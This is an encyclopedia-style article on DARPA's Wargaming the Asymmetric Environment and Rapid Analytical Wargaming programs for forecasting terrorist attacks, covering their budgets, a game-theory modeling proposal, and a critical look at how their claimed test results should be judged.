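# DARPA's programs to predict terrorist attacks: Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment and Rapid Analytical Wargaming

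## What the two programs were and where they sat

Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment (WAE) was a research program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that built computer models of particular terrorist groups to forecast their next attacks. A companion program, Rapid Analytical Wargaming (RAW), was to put such models into a fast simulation of a whole region, including its governments, leaders and terrorist groups. Both belonged to DARPA's Information Awareness Office (IAO). Congress closed the office in September 2003 but let the two programs continue.

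DARPA funds research for the US Department of Defense. In its Fact File, DARPA (2002) described its charter as preventing technological surprise from harming national security by sponsoring high-risk research with large potential benefits. The agency does little of the research itself. Its program managers award contracts to universities, companies and government laboratories, and if a prototype works, another agency adopts it. DARPA creates and disbands the offices above the managers as its interests change. A program could therefore change offices partway through, as WAE did, without anyone having judged it a success or a failure.

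### What "asymmetric" meant

The word "asymmetric" in WAE's title was fashionable in American defense circles around 2000, and people used it loosely. Whittaker (2000), in *Asymmetric Wargaming*, a MITRE Corporation paper funded by DARPA, complained that speakers seldom distinguished among its several meanings. Whittaker argued that asymmetry basically means one side shifting the balance between attack and defense in its own favor. That side uses unconventional and relatively cheap methods to exploit gaps in the opponent's defenses or limits the opponent places on its own attacks. By Whittaker's test, an asymmetric attack costs much less to mount than to defend against, and an asymmetric defense costs more to penetrate than to set up.

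Whittaker's main examples came from the Kosovo war of 1999. Yugoslav and Serbian forces parked tanks in the middle of villages, knowing NATO would hold back for fear of killing civilians. They put turrets back on tanks NATO had destroyed, which fooled the people assessing the damage and raised the average cost of each real kill. They also drove refugees over the border, and NATO intelligence experts believed one purpose was to swamp the alliance's troops in Macedonia with a relief crisis.

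DARPA defined the asymmetric threat narrowly. Its *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002), one of the forms on which the agency explains its research spending to Congress, describes the threat as an unconventional but highly lethal attack by "a loosely organized group of transnational terrorists" or another faction trying to influence US policy. Such a group is smaller than a state's army and leaves fewer traces to observe. In budget sheets from June 2001, before the September 11 attacks, DARPA had already written that the United States would need to detect small, loosely organized groups as they planned an attack.

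### Wargames in 2000

A military wargame plays out a conflict to train staff, analyze a plan or rehearse a mission. In the Defense Department games that Whittaker described, a "blue" team played the American side, a "red" team played the enemy and a "white" team refereed, sometimes with further teams for allies and neutrals. Computer simulations could add artificial forces, which trainees in the field saw on their own command equipment. Setting up a scenario took a lot of labor, and a support team had to stand by during the run to correct simulated units that went off track. The most detailed simulations were especially prone to irrational behavior.

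Whittaker found that the games concentrated on attrition, meaning the losses that two conventional forces inflict on each other. He then listed further shortfalls, which he drew from a 1999 requirements document for the Joint Simulation System, a large training simulation then in development:

- Existing models left out much of what armed forces do, including information operations and "operations other than war" such as peacekeeping.
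- Simulations of transport, logistics, intelligence and special operations meshed poorly with the combat models.
- The strategic effects of an attack hardly registered, and staff had to inject them by tedious workarounds.
- A simulation could supply a foreign army's organization and equipment, but credible enemy strategy and tactics still required people to play the enemy by hand.
- Scenarios could take many staff-months to develop.
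- Graphics and performance had fallen behind those of commercial games.

The hand-played enemy mattered most for WAE. A simulation of a tank battle can model the enemy commander crudely and still represent the tanks, their ranges and their rates of fire. A terrorist group has little equipment to model, so a simulation of one depends almost entirely on representing how the group makes decisions.

Some designers had already tried to include politics and society in a game. SPECTRUM, which the Army's National Simulation Center developed in the mid-1990s, described a region by 21 political, economic and social indicators. Its designers chose them and scored them from 1 to 100 by a Delphi process, a structured way of pooling expert opinion. Another 28 indicators, including leadership, cohesiveness and aggressiveness, described groups within the population, and 24 factors tracked what people cared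 about and how satisfied they were. As satisfaction fell during an exercise, the program generated more riots and disorder. SPECTRUM relied on scores that experts had assigned, whereas part of the work that DARPA started under WAE tried to extract predictive models from records of past behavior.

### From wargame to forecasting program

WAE began in fiscal year 2000, which ran from October 1999 to September 2000. (Budget and schedule years below are also fiscal years.) Larry Willis, in DARPA's Information Systems Office, managed it. During that first year the office launched several efforts, some to work on the historical data and others to find more flexible modeling techniques. Whittaker's paper, which proposed game theory, was one of the latter.

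At first the program was about wargames in the ordinary sense. In the June 2001 budget sheets DARPA promised "real time operational wargaming in an asymmetric environment". Much like Whittaker, the agency complained that existing games took moves in sequence, gave every opponent the same generic behavior and scripted the enemy's behavior. WAE was to put models of adversary behavior into a game with several intelligent players, some hostile, some friendly and some neutral.

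By February 2002, eight months later, the emphasis had moved to forecasting. DARPA described WAE's mission as tools to help analysts and decision makers "anticipate, predict, and intervene against terrorists". The forecasting rested on the hypothesis that outside political and cultural events trigger a group's decision to attack. The game was kept as a way to test interventions on a modeled opponent. For 2002 the agency planned test sites with the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Joint Staff or other partners, and models that would give finer detail on tactic, target, place and time. For 2003 it planned to build the models into an automated system for indications and warning, the intelligence task of watching for signs of a coming attack, and to have the same partners test it.

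DARPA's planned tasks for 2001 included developing "challenge problems and associated test criteria". When the agency later listed WAE's accomplishments for that year, it reported "initial and successful" prediction experiments and the handover of baseline models to operational partners, but it did not mention the criteria. DARPA may still have developed them, but readers cannot tell from the public sheets what counted as success.

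### The Information Awareness Office

At the time of the September 11 attacks, DARPA had counterterrorism projects scattered over several of its technical offices, according to Robert Popp, the IAO's deputy director, in *Researchers Leave Terrorists Nowhere to Hide*, an article from the defense electronics association AFCEA. In January 2002 the agency moved them, along with WAE, into the new office. Its director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair. Tony Tether, then head of DARPA, recalled in the Department of Defense's *DARPA Director Tony Tether* that he took Poindexter to the Pentagon for approval before starting, mostly because of the sensitivity around Poindexter.

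The IAO's job was to use information technology to counter terrorism and other asymmetric threats. Its central effort, Total Information Awareness (TIA), aimed to combine the office's separate tools into one prototype system that would help analysts find terrorists and understand their plans in time to stop them. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003 because the old name had given some people the impression that the system would compile dossiers on US citizens.

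The fullest official account of the office is the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), which Congress had demanded. It divides the IAO's work into four groups: the TIA system itself, language translation, data search and pattern recognition, and "advanced collaborative and decision support". WAE and RAW belonged to the decision-support group, along with Genoa II, which was meant to help teams of analysts reason together, and FutureMAP, which would have used markets in futures contracts to estimate the chance of events such as attacks. The report treats all four programs as secondary and describes them in an appendix.

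WAE was closely tied to TIA from the beginning. In a second *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2002), DARPA listed WAE among the programs whose technology TIA would integrate. In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, a conference speech that August, Poindexter (2002) called WAE "an essential component of our modeling efforts" and introduced Willis as its leader.

Poindexter did not mention RAW in the speech, and the department named no manager for it in its report. In February 2002 DARPA had listed it separately from WAE, under a software project. The goal was a simulation that ran faster than real time, for training, analysis and operations against conventional and unconventional opponents. By May 2003 the design was more ambitious and relied heavily on WAE. RAW would combine predictive models of countries, key leaders and terrorist groups, built with WAE's methods, with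 models of decision-making and software that pulled current information from incoming sources. Users would be able to follow a region as events unfolded and quickly wargame what the United States and its allies might do. The department expected to include RAW in TIA experiments in 2005 at the earliest.

### The planned money

Two official reports from 2003 cover the programs' budgets. The Congressional Research Service updated its *Total Information Awareness Programs* in March, using DARPA's budget sheets from the year before, and the Defense Department issued its own report in May.

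| Program and source | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAE, Congressional Research Service | 6.9 | 15.8 | 18.5 (request) | not given | not given |
| WAE, Department of Defense | not given | 14.8 | 18.6 | 8.2 | 0 |
| RAW, Congressional Research Service | 0 | 0 | 4.0 (request) | not given | not given |
| RAW, Department of Defense | not given | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

*Millions of US dollars, by fiscal year.*

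WAE was a large program by the office's standards. Its 2003 request was about 13 percent of the $137.5 million for the whole IAO, and nearly twice the $10 million for the TIA integration effort that drew most of the public attention. Only one line in the Congressional Research Service's breakdown was larger, and it combined four language programs. DARPA's figure for 2001 and the department's figures for 2002 through 2004 add up to a planned total of about $48.5 million, excluding the program's first year.

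In June 2001, DARPA planned to spend $16.8 million on WAE in 2002. Later sources put the figure at $15.8 million (February 2002) and $14.8 million (May 2003). These differences look like ordinary budget revisions. The Congressional Research Service listed WAE under a different budget project from the one in DARPA's own sheets, though the amounts match.

The disagreement over RAW matters more. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a new start for that year, with a request of $4.0 million. Two months later the department showed no money for it before 2004 and gave 2007 as its final year. The department did not explain the one-year delay, and a schedule of milestones was still "under consideration". When Congress acted in September 2003, fiscal 2004 had not begun, so RAW was still a plan. WAE had by then been running for nearly four years and had about one year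 left.

### What survives

Nearly everything known about how WAE was supposed to work comes from the people who ran it or received its funding, through the budget sheets, the report to Congress, the speeches and Whittaker's paper. These are good evidence of what DARPA intended and when. There is much less evidence on whether the models predicted anything, largely single sentences in the same documents and a few short press items. Popp told his interviewer that the technology had already had some success, and StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2001), a one-paragraph news note, described a trial on past attacks. People outside the program wrote mainly about its politics. Congress's researchers covered its funding and oversight, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), an audit of TIA, came out that December, after Congress had already acted.

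In the public descriptions of WAE, neither DARPA nor the Defense Department included a model, listed a model's variables or named any group the program had modeled. DARPA used both open and classified data to develop the conceptual framework behind the models, and gave early versions to operational partners inside the government.

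## How the models were meant to work: the design documents

In the May 2003 report to Congress, DARPA based WAE's trigger hypothesis on the idea that groups may vary how they attack, but decide to attack when they think outside events make it politically advantageous. A model of a group would therefore have to include the events that group reacts to. Software could then monitor for similar events and warn of an attack earlier than analysts could by following the preparations.

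DARPA called this an extension of "a solid core of behavioral science research" but cited none of it. Larry Willis, WAE's manager, gave his talk at the agency's 2002 conference an even broader title, "Predicting Human Behavior" (DARPA 2002).

### Triggers and preparations

Analysts at the time mostly tracked a group's planning and logistics. DARPA regarded WAE as a complement to that work and gave three reasons for taking a different approach.

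One reason was that WAE had a narrower question. An analyst who tracks logistics tries to assess everything a group is capable of, whereas WAE looked only for what leads the group to use its capability. Another reason was secrecy. Covert groups disguise and vary their preparations, so DARPA expected most predictive patterns to disappear at that level of detail. A group cannot disguise a peace conference or a troop deployment, and if it reacts to such events consistently, the pattern should appear in information that is easy to get. Finally, DARPA wanted triggers that the United States could do something about.

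The secrecy argument is sound, but political news is so plentiful that almost any attack comes soon after something that looks like a provocation. If a researcher compares a group's attacks with 100 kinds of unrelated events, about five will pass the usual 5 percent test of statistical significance by chance. Whether WAE's triggers were better than such chance matches depends on how the modelers chose them, which DARPA did not explain in the report.

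The date of an attack is also hard to forecast, because a group prompted to act by an event could then take days or years to prepare. The model needs an estimate of that delay, and the best evidence for it is the planning and logistics that WAE set aside. The two approaches probably depended on each other more than DARPA's contrast suggests.

### One set of models, two products

DARPA wanted each warning to describe the coming attack in some detail. A model's planned outputs were:

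- whether the group would attack or not
- the characteristics of the target
- the tactic
- the geographical region
- the timeframe
- the group's vulnerabilities

The attack-or-no-attack forecast comes from *Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment (WAE)*, a program description on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. It links to DARPA's own WAE page and reads like the agency's text. DARPA's report lists the other five items, and the EFF page has "motivating factors" in place of vulnerabilities. Both refer to target "characteristics", which suggests that a model would predict a type of target, such as an embassy, rather than a particular building.

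DARPA planned to build two products on these models. The first was a warning system, specific to each group, that would continuously monitor for signs of an attack. The second was a game for "information operations", the military's term for using information to influence an opponent's decisions. Officials would try moves against a modeled group and see how it was likely to react, given its motivations and weaknesses. Their options were to "deflect, deter, and defeat" the group. DARPA did not define these terms, but they presumably mean diverting the group from its plan, persuading it not to attack, and stopping it.

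DARPA scheduled separate "prediction" and "emulation" experiments. The name "emulation" suggests that the second kind was meant to test how well a model could imitate the group it represented. According to the EFF page, DARPA planned to extend the warning models to more groups in 2002 and to develop models of how to intervene against particular groups in 2003.

The game depended on DARPA's third reason. If a group reacts to what the United States and its allies do, the United States controls some of its triggers. DARPA proposed to make US behavior part of an information campaign against the group. For instance, if a model showed that a group tended to attack after a certain kind of military exercise, officials could postpone the exercise in the game and see what the modeled group did.

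A warning system needs only a reliable sign, but officials choosing an intervention need to know the cause, and a record of past attacks mostly gives correlations. For example, high regional tension might lead to both the exercises and the attacks. An exercise would then still be a useful warning, but postponing it would not prevent an attack. Acting on the model also makes it harder to check, because if no attack follows, officials cannot easily tell whether they deterred one or responded to a false alarm.

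### Replacing the scripted enemy

DARPA did not explain in its report how a modeled group would choose between actions. Whittaker's paper for MITRE, from WAE's first year, contains a detailed proposal.

Whittaker argued that the builders of military simulations worked in the wrong order, starting with organization and weapons and leaving command decisions until near the end. The simulated units often failed to notice opportunities or approaching disasters, and enemies that followed fixed rules sooner or later became predictable. Whittaker thought more detail would not solve these problems. One information-warfare unit apparently profiled foreign decision makers by some twenty factors, including education, religion, health and ambition, and Whittaker thought a model with that many variables would accumulate enormous errors.

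The proposal replaced the script with players who each maximize a payoff. The modeler lists every player's options and gives each combination of options a value for each player. Software then works out what the players should do. The modeler has to specify what each outcome is worth to the group, but no longer has to describe how an attack unfolds. Adding an actor means extending the list of payoffs and solving the game again, and the computer can do much of this before the wargame starts.

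A solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. In some games each player has one option that is best whatever the opponent does. Whittaker's second example has no such option:

| | B plays option 1 | B plays option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays option 1 | −3 | 4 |
| A plays option 2 | 2 | −5 |

*Payoffs to player A. The game is zero-sum, so B receives the same amount with the opposite sign.*

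No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both play option 1, A loses 3 and would rather switch to option 2, which gains 2. B then switches to option 2, and A loses 5. A goes back to option 1 and gains 4. B then goes back to option 1 too, and the cycle starts over. Each player therefore has to choose at random with the right probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

Let q be the probability that A plays option 1. A's expected payoff is then:

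- against B's option 1: −3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 5q
- against B's option 2: 4q − 5(1 − q) = 9q − 5

A wants the worse of these two results to be as good as possible. As q rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the worse result is best when they are equal. Setting 2 − 5q = 9q − 5 gives q = 1/2. A mixes the options 50/50 and expects −1/2 either way.

B's mix follows the same way. If B plays option 1 with probability r, A expects 4 − 7r from option 1 and 7r − 5 from option 2. B sets these equal so that A gains nothing by favoring either option. B therefore plays option 1 with probability 9/14, or about 64 percent, and option 2 with probability 5/14. The value of the game is −1/2 to A and +1/2 to B.

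Whittaker's equilibrium is correct, but the discussion of it contains one error. Whittaker wrote that if A plays option 1 less than half the time, B should play option 1 more. B should play option 2 more, because at q = 0.4, for example, A expects 0 against B's option 1 and −1.4 against option 2.

### Good opponents and poor forecasts

Whittaker liked mixed strategies because they would make a simulated enemy rational without making it repetitive. That helps in a wargame but limits forecasting, since a player who randomizes well is deliberately unpredictable. If B were a terrorist group and analysts knew every payoff exactly, they could still predict only a 64 percent chance that it would choose option 1. DARPA's 2003 description of WAE's technical approach covered triggers and predictive patterns but did not mention payoffs or equilibria. It is unclear how much of Whittaker's proposal the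 program used.

The proposal fits the second product better. Whittaker's list of research needs included ways to adjust the payoffs so that the players move to a politically more desirable equilibrium, which is close to what DARPA later meant by intervention. For example, suppose A, the defender, takes precautions and loses only 1 instead of 3 when both sides play option 1. In the new equilibrium, B plays option 1 more often, 75 percent of the time instead of 64, even though B gains less from it. The precautions make A's own option 1 more attractive, and B has to play option 1 more to offset this. A's expected payoff still rises from −1/2 to +1/4, but an official who judged the precautions by counting attacks of that type would think they had failed.

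### Learning payoffs from past attacks

The payoffs in the example are invented. For a real group, Whittaker suggested starting with an "ABC" database, for antecedent, behavior and consequent. Each entry would record selected circumstances before an event, what the group did, and a score for how well the action succeeded. From the group's history, modelers would work out its mixed strategy, meaning how often it had chosen each option in given circumstances. They would then use intelligence on its ideology, beliefs, capabilities and objectives to find payoffs under which this behavior made sense. This would give them a hypothetical game that they could refine as new information came in.

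Whittaker suggested two machine-learning methods for extracting and refining such models, but did not apply either to data on terrorists. In genetic programming, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that score best, and recombines and alters them over many rounds. In reinforcement learning, a simulated player tries actions and gradually favors those that bring higher rewards.

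Whittaker cited a June 2000 report by David Fogel of Natural Selection, another DARPA contractor, as an example of evolving neural networks from ABC databases to predict behavior from antecedents. This method predicts behavior directly from circumstances, without using payoffs, so it looks closer to the trigger models DARPA described later. Whittaker saw an advantage in payoffs because people can inspect them and because they can explain behavior that otherwise seems irrational.

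Whittaker was frank about the difficulties:

- Classical game theory assumes that all players know each other's options and payoffs. Whittaker called this probably the greatest obstacle to using it in practice. In the 1960s John Harsanyi showed how to handle missing knowledge by having players assign probabilities to what they do not know, but a modeler then has to supply those probabilities.
- Payoffs change over time, and the methods that allow for this are mostly practical only for two directly opposed players.
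- A game can have many equilibria, and a forecaster has to pick the one the players will actually reach.
- A real group may not see all its options or be able to work out its best response.

Whittaker also left open whether software could identify the players, options and payoffs automatically, and how analysts would know that a game had gone out of date.

The small historical record is another obstacle. StrategyPage reported a trial that used 66 terrorist actions over 17 years, or fewer than four a year. Even if one group had carried out all 66 and faced the same two choices each time, as player B does in the example, the sample would give only a rough estimate of how often it chose each option. If its true rate for option 1 were 64 percent, the rate in a sample of 66 would usually fall between 53 and 76 percent. From that rate, an analyst could infer only one fact about the payoffs, the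 ratio of A's preference for option 1 when B plays option 2 (a difference of 9) to A's preference for option 2 when B plays option 1 (a difference of 5). The true ratio is 1.8, but estimates from such samples would usually range from about 1.1 to 3.1.

Observing more attacks would narrow the range but not determine the payoffs, because quite different games can lead to the same behavior. If A's payoffs were 0 and 9 in the first row and 5 and 0 in the second, B would still play option 1 exactly 9/14 of the time, but A would gain more than 3 per round on average instead of losing 1/2. Whittaker noted a milder case, that rescaling a player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged, and concluded that modelers need not find the absolute values.

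A subtler problem is that B's frequencies at a mixed equilibrium depend on *A's* payoffs, since B chooses them to keep A indifferent. This does not matter in a zero-sum game, where each side's payoffs are the reverse of the other's. But a terrorist group and the US government do not want exactly opposite things, so an analyst would learn more about the government's payoffs than about the group's from the group's choices at such an equilibrium.

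Real attacks also involve more than two options. Even if target, tactic, region and timeframe each had only three possible values, there would be 81 combinations, more than the number of attacks in the trial. To learn that an event is a trigger, a modeler also needs data that a list of attacks leaves out, namely the times when the event occurred and the group did not attack.

A modeler could not infer a group's payoffs from a few dozen attacks alone, so most of the model's content would have to come from experts' judgments about the group. A simple model that forecast only whether a group would attack, based on one or two triggers, would need much less data, and WAE's approach is more plausible for that purpose. Data on catastrophic attacks are even scarcer. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, later studied such events for the Defense Department and described the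 historical record as sparse or nonexistent.

Evolving Logic, another contractor of the Information Awareness Office, dealt with missing knowledge by testing plans against many plausible futures instead of forecasting. Bankes, Lempert and Popper (2003) described their company's software in *Computer Assisted Reasoning for Robust Strategies*. It generates the futures, which can include different models of how an adversary reasons, and can calculate a plan's "regret" in each one, meaning how much worse the plan does than the alternatives. Planners then look for a strategy that works well across many futures. Applied to WAE's problem, this would mean trying many sets of payoffs consistent with a group's record instead of settling on one. But Bankes and colleagues did not mention WAE, and the only DARPA program they listed as a customer was Genoa II, so their work was a neighboring project and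 is not evidence of how WAE's models worked.

### From one group to a region

RAW's design had three parts: predictive models, software for extracting current information, and analytical decision models. The predictive models would use WAE's approach and tools, and DARPA planned to take the extraction software from its other programs. It did not name those programs, but an obvious candidate was TIDES, the office's program for detecting, extracting and summarizing information across languages. DARPA still had to develop the decision models, together with the agencies that would use them. The decision models would combine several kinds of computer reasoning, but DARPA did not explain how what they would do differed from what the predictive models would do.

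A WAE model could take its triggers from the news, but RAW was to simulate a region faster than real time, so it would have to generate future events itself. One actor's simulated decision could then trigger another's attack, and errors would build up along the chain. If a forecast depended on three such steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time.

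The number of possible outcomes grows quickly too. Whittaker's example has two players with two options each, which gives four outcomes. Ten players with five options each would have nearly 10 million, and under Whittaker's scheme every outcome needs a value for every player. DARPA had not committed to using game theory in RAW, but any simulation with that many interacting parties would need a way to ignore most of the possible outcomes.

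DARPA also hoped that RAW would produce "emergent" behavior, meaning results that arose from the interaction and that nobody had written into any single model. It planned to test the system against historical and real-time data. Historical data is a weak check on emergent behavior because the most interesting results would have no precedent.

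## What the reported tests show

DARPA claimed several times that WAE's models had passed tests, but it gave no scores. The most specific public account came from an outside publication, StrategyPage, which reported on June 15, 2001, that DARPA had run a wargame on 66 terrorist actions from the previous 17 years and that it "was able to predict what the terrorists actually did". StrategyPage did not name WAE, though no other known DARPA program fits the description as well. It cited no document or official, and DARPA did not repeat the numbers in its program description or its report to Congress.

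DARPA's own claims were broader and vaguer. In a program description written during fiscal 2002 and available on the EFF site, DARPA said it had tested models of "select terrorist individuals and organizations" "historically, and in some cases operationally", with statistically significant results. It said it had given several of the models to military and intelligence partners. In its May 2003 report, DARPA wrote that it and its partners had "validated" several group models against real-time and historical data, and that the first transfers to users took place in fiscal 2002.

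These claims probably overlap. DARPA scheduled its first prediction experiments for April to June, the third quarter of the fiscal year, and StrategyPage's note appeared in the same period. The 66-action backtest may therefore be the work that DARPA listed in its budget sheets as "initial and successful" experiments, and part of what it later called validation.

None of the accounts includes:

- the hit rate, meaning the share of attacks that the models predicted
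- the number of false alarms
- the score of a simple rule, or of an experienced analyst, on the same cases
- whether the modelers kept some attacks aside for testing
- the names of the groups (DARPA identified the next ones to model only as "Tier 0" and "Tier 1")

StrategyPage added that DARPA was already using the system to monitor active groups. The September 11 attacks came less than three months later. DARPA did not mention in either of its later descriptions whether a model gave any warning that summer, or whether it had a model of al-Qaeda. A correct warning would have been good publicity for WAE in 2002, so the silence is mild evidence that there was none, although DARPA might have kept one secret. The silence is not evidence that a model failed, because DARPA may have modeled only other groups, and those models could not have predicted an al-Qaeda attack.

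### The order of the experiments

The May 2003 report includes a schedule for the whole program:

| Experiments | Scheduled quarters (fiscal years) |
|---|---|
| Prediction | third quarter of "01/02"; second quarter of 2004 |
| Emulation | third and fourth quarters of 2002; second quarter of 2003 to the end of 2004 |
| Generalization | first and fourth quarters of 2003; second and third quarters of 2004 |
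| Test and transition | second quarter of 2003 to the end of 2004 |

DARPA did not define "generalization", but it presumably meant checking whether a model, or the method behind it, worked on groups or periods other than those the researchers had started with. The first such experiment was due between October and December 2002. DARPA had begun handing over models before then, so on this schedule the first users received them before their wider validity had been tested. The transfers show that some agencies were willing to try the models, which is weaker evidence that the models worked than a test score would be.

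RAW was still only a plan, so it had no results. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002) describes an earlier version of the plan, which included testing RAW's first gaming technologies against existing analytical tools and recent real-world scenarios. A similar comparison for WAE would have shown whether its models improved on what analysts already had.

### What "statistically significant" can mean

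A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. This is a weak test of a warning system. For example, a hypothetical model could run for 17 years, or 884 weeks, and either issue a warning or not each week. Assuming the 66 actions fell in different weeks, the model warns in 70 percent of those weeks and in 20 percent of the others. Only the 66 actions and the 17 years come from StrategyPage.

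| | Attack weeks | Quiet weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 46 | 164 | 210 |
| No warning | 20 | 654 | 674 |
| Total | 66 | 818 | 884 |

This model easily beats chance. Its 210 warnings caught 46 attack weeks, while 210 random warnings would catch about 16. But only 22 percent of the model's warnings are right. Its overall accuracy is 79 percent, lower than the 92.5 percent a forecaster would achieve by never warning. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a forecaster who never warns is useless. The model at least separates weeks with a 22 percent risk of attack from weeks with a 3 percent risk.

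A much worse model, one that caught only 23 attack weeks and gave the same 164 false alarms, could also produce a significant result. Random warnings would catch about 14 attack weeks on average, and would catch 23 or more less than 1 percent of the time. DARPA could truthfully have called this model's results statistically significant, even though it would miss nearly two thirds of the attack weeks and 88 percent of its warnings would be wrong.

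Whether 164 false alarms are too many depends on what officials do about each one. They amount to slightly less than one a month. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) suggests, as an illustration, that one false alarm a month might be reasonable if an alarm only led to a closer look with better tools. Closing embassies ten times a year in response to false alarms would be harder to justify.

The example makes the favorable assumption that one group carried out all 66 actions. StrategyPage did not report how many groups were involved, and WAE built a separate model for each group. If six groups had shared the attacks equally, each would have had 11 attack weeks in 17 years. At the same 70 and 20 percent rates, only about 4 percent of the warnings from each group's model would be right.

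StrategyPage also did not mention any periods without attacks. A test on attacks alone cannot measure false alarms, so a program that always predicted an attack would get a perfect score. The wording of the note suggests that the system may instead have predicted what kind of attack each group carried out. That result also needs a baseline, because if a group uses bombs in 80 percent of its attacks, a forecaster who always answers "bomb" will be right 80 percent of the time.

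### Choosing triggers after the event

A modeler can find a possible trigger for almost any attack in political news, and one who works from historical records already knows which attacks need a trigger. This hindsight can greatly inflate a model's accuracy in a backtest.

Suppose a modeler accepts 12 kinds of event as provocations, and each kind occurs about twice a year at random. The modeler counts an attack as triggered if any of these events occurred in the four weeks before it. About 84 percent of attacks will then have a trigger even if the group ignores these events. In a backtest on 66 attacks, that is about 56 apparent successes. The modeler could discover the problem by checking days without attacks, because about 84 percent of them also have such an event in the preceding four weeks.

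Picking the best trigger from a long list causes a different error. Suppose 100 kinds of event are unrelated to a group's attacks, and each has a 20 percent chance of occurring shortly before any given attack. A typical one will precede about 13 of the 66 attacks, but the best will precede about 21 or 22 by chance. If the modeler chooses that one and tests it on the same 66 attacks, the result will be inflated by more than half. That kind of event will probably precede only about 13 of the next 66 attacks.

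The usual protection is to build the model on some of the attacks and test it on the rest. JASON warned that this works only once. If researchers look at the test result and then improve the model, they have in effect used the test attacks to build it, and they need new ones. With 66 attacks, few are left for new tests. Holding attacks back also fails if the experts who describe the circumstances of each attack already know what the group did, since they tend to remember events that seem to explain the attack.

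A forecast made before the event avoids all these problems, so DARPA's most valuable claim is that it tested some models operationally, or on real-time data. Such tests accumulate slowly. If live monitoring began around June 2001, it had run for little more than a year by the end of fiscal 2002 and for about two years by May 2003. At the rate in StrategyPage's note, about four attacks occur each year.

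In a typical year, the hypothetical model that catches 70 percent of attack weeks would catch three of four and give about ten false alarms, a result barely significant at the usual 5 percent level. In about one year out of three, it would catch two or fewer, which would not be significant. A year of live monitoring on this scale therefore could not reliably distinguish a good model from a poor one. Monitoring several groups at once would help, but DARPA did not report how many it monitored.

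### Rare events and repeated ones

JASON's 2009 study contains the best-known argument against predicting terrorist attacks. The study covered catastrophic attacks, on the scale of September 11 or with weapons of mass destruction. Robert Popp, the former deputy director of the Information Awareness Office, was among those who briefed the panel. JASON concluded that nobody can validate a model of an event that has not happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". Even if such a model were correct, officials would find out only when it was too late to prevent the attack.

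The argument does not apply directly to WAE, which modeled groups that attacked repeatedly. If a group carries out several attacks a year, researchers can record their forecasts and count how many come true. JASON similarly recommended using models to predict small events that happen often enough to check, and then stating explicitly how small events relate to large ones. It also doubted that data on one group would apply to another, and gave the IRA and al-Qaeda as an example. That doubt supports WAE's decision to model each group separately, but separate modeling leaves each model with fewer attacks to learn from.

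This reply has limits, because correct forecasts of a group's car bombings would not show that a model could forecast the same group's first attack with hijacked airliners. WAE might have avoided part of this problem, because its trigger hypothesis held that the decision to attack depends on outside events, whatever method the group uses. But its warning still might not reveal how large the attack would be. JASON saw the same problem in earthquake prediction, where seismologists learn only afterward which small shocks led to a large one. Groups also change their behavior in response to countermeasures, so a model that passed its tests can become outdated.

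JASON's questions for judging a predictive model apply well to WAE. They include whether the test data were independent of the data used to build the model, whether anyone had used the model on events whose outcome was still unknown, and whether the developers counted their bad predictions as well as the good ones. The panel illustrated the last point with earthquake prediction in China, which would have seemed to work to someone who heard only about the government's successful prediction of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake at Haicheng. The government gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake that killed about a quarter of a million people, and more than thirty widely publicized warnings in the late 1990s all proved false.

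JASON did show that a different kind of forecast is possible, using a curve that Clauset and colleagues had fitted to deaths in terrorist attacks from 1968 to mid-2006. On that curve, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 240 times rarer. The panel estimated a 7 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 somewhere in the world within ten years. This estimate could help a government decide how much to spend on protection, but it does not identify a group, a place or a date. Aftergood (2009) pointed out in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* that the estimate assumes rare and common attacks belong to one continuum, which JASON could not establish.

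Some people had urged the government to suspend normal scientific standards so that models could go into service quickly. JASON understood the urgency but called the advice misguided.

### A test that DARPA published

DARPA did publish detailed results for a later program, Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), which was meant to predict enemy movements in a city battle. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) described two experiments from 2005 that compared the software with a staff of four experienced people.

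Each comparison consisted of two simulated battles with the same mission and starting positions. A "blue" commander fought one battle with RAID's predictions and the other with the staff's. The two battles were several days apart, and their order varied. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents. They were not told which kind of opponent they faced, and in interviews afterward they could not tell. The program's goals for this phase, set in advance, were to predict at least 30 minutes ahead and to help a small staff score as high as a larger one working without the software.

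Blue did better with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff. RAID's predictions of enemy teams' locations were off by about half as much as the staff's. RAID detected four of the nine feints the insurgents attempted and the staff detected three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledged was not significant.

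Ownby and Kott were less careful with the overall result. They claimed "statistically significant evidence" that RAID was at least as accurate and effective as the staff, but reported 81 percent significance for the score difference, below the 95 percent researchers usually require. A fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 18 tosses about 24 percent of the time. The experiments are encouraging, especially on enemy movements, but they do not establish that commanders fought better with RAID. Ownby and Kott published the scores and the number of pairs, so readers can check their claim, but readers have no such data for WAE's "statistically significant" results.

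RAID's success is not evidence for WAE, because RAID's task was far easier. The software had the exact position of every fighter on both sides, predicted only half an hour ahead, and could compare its predictions with events repeatedly within a two-hour game. WAE had to forecast decisions by hidden groups over unknown delays, with only a few attacks a year to learn from.

### Later attempts

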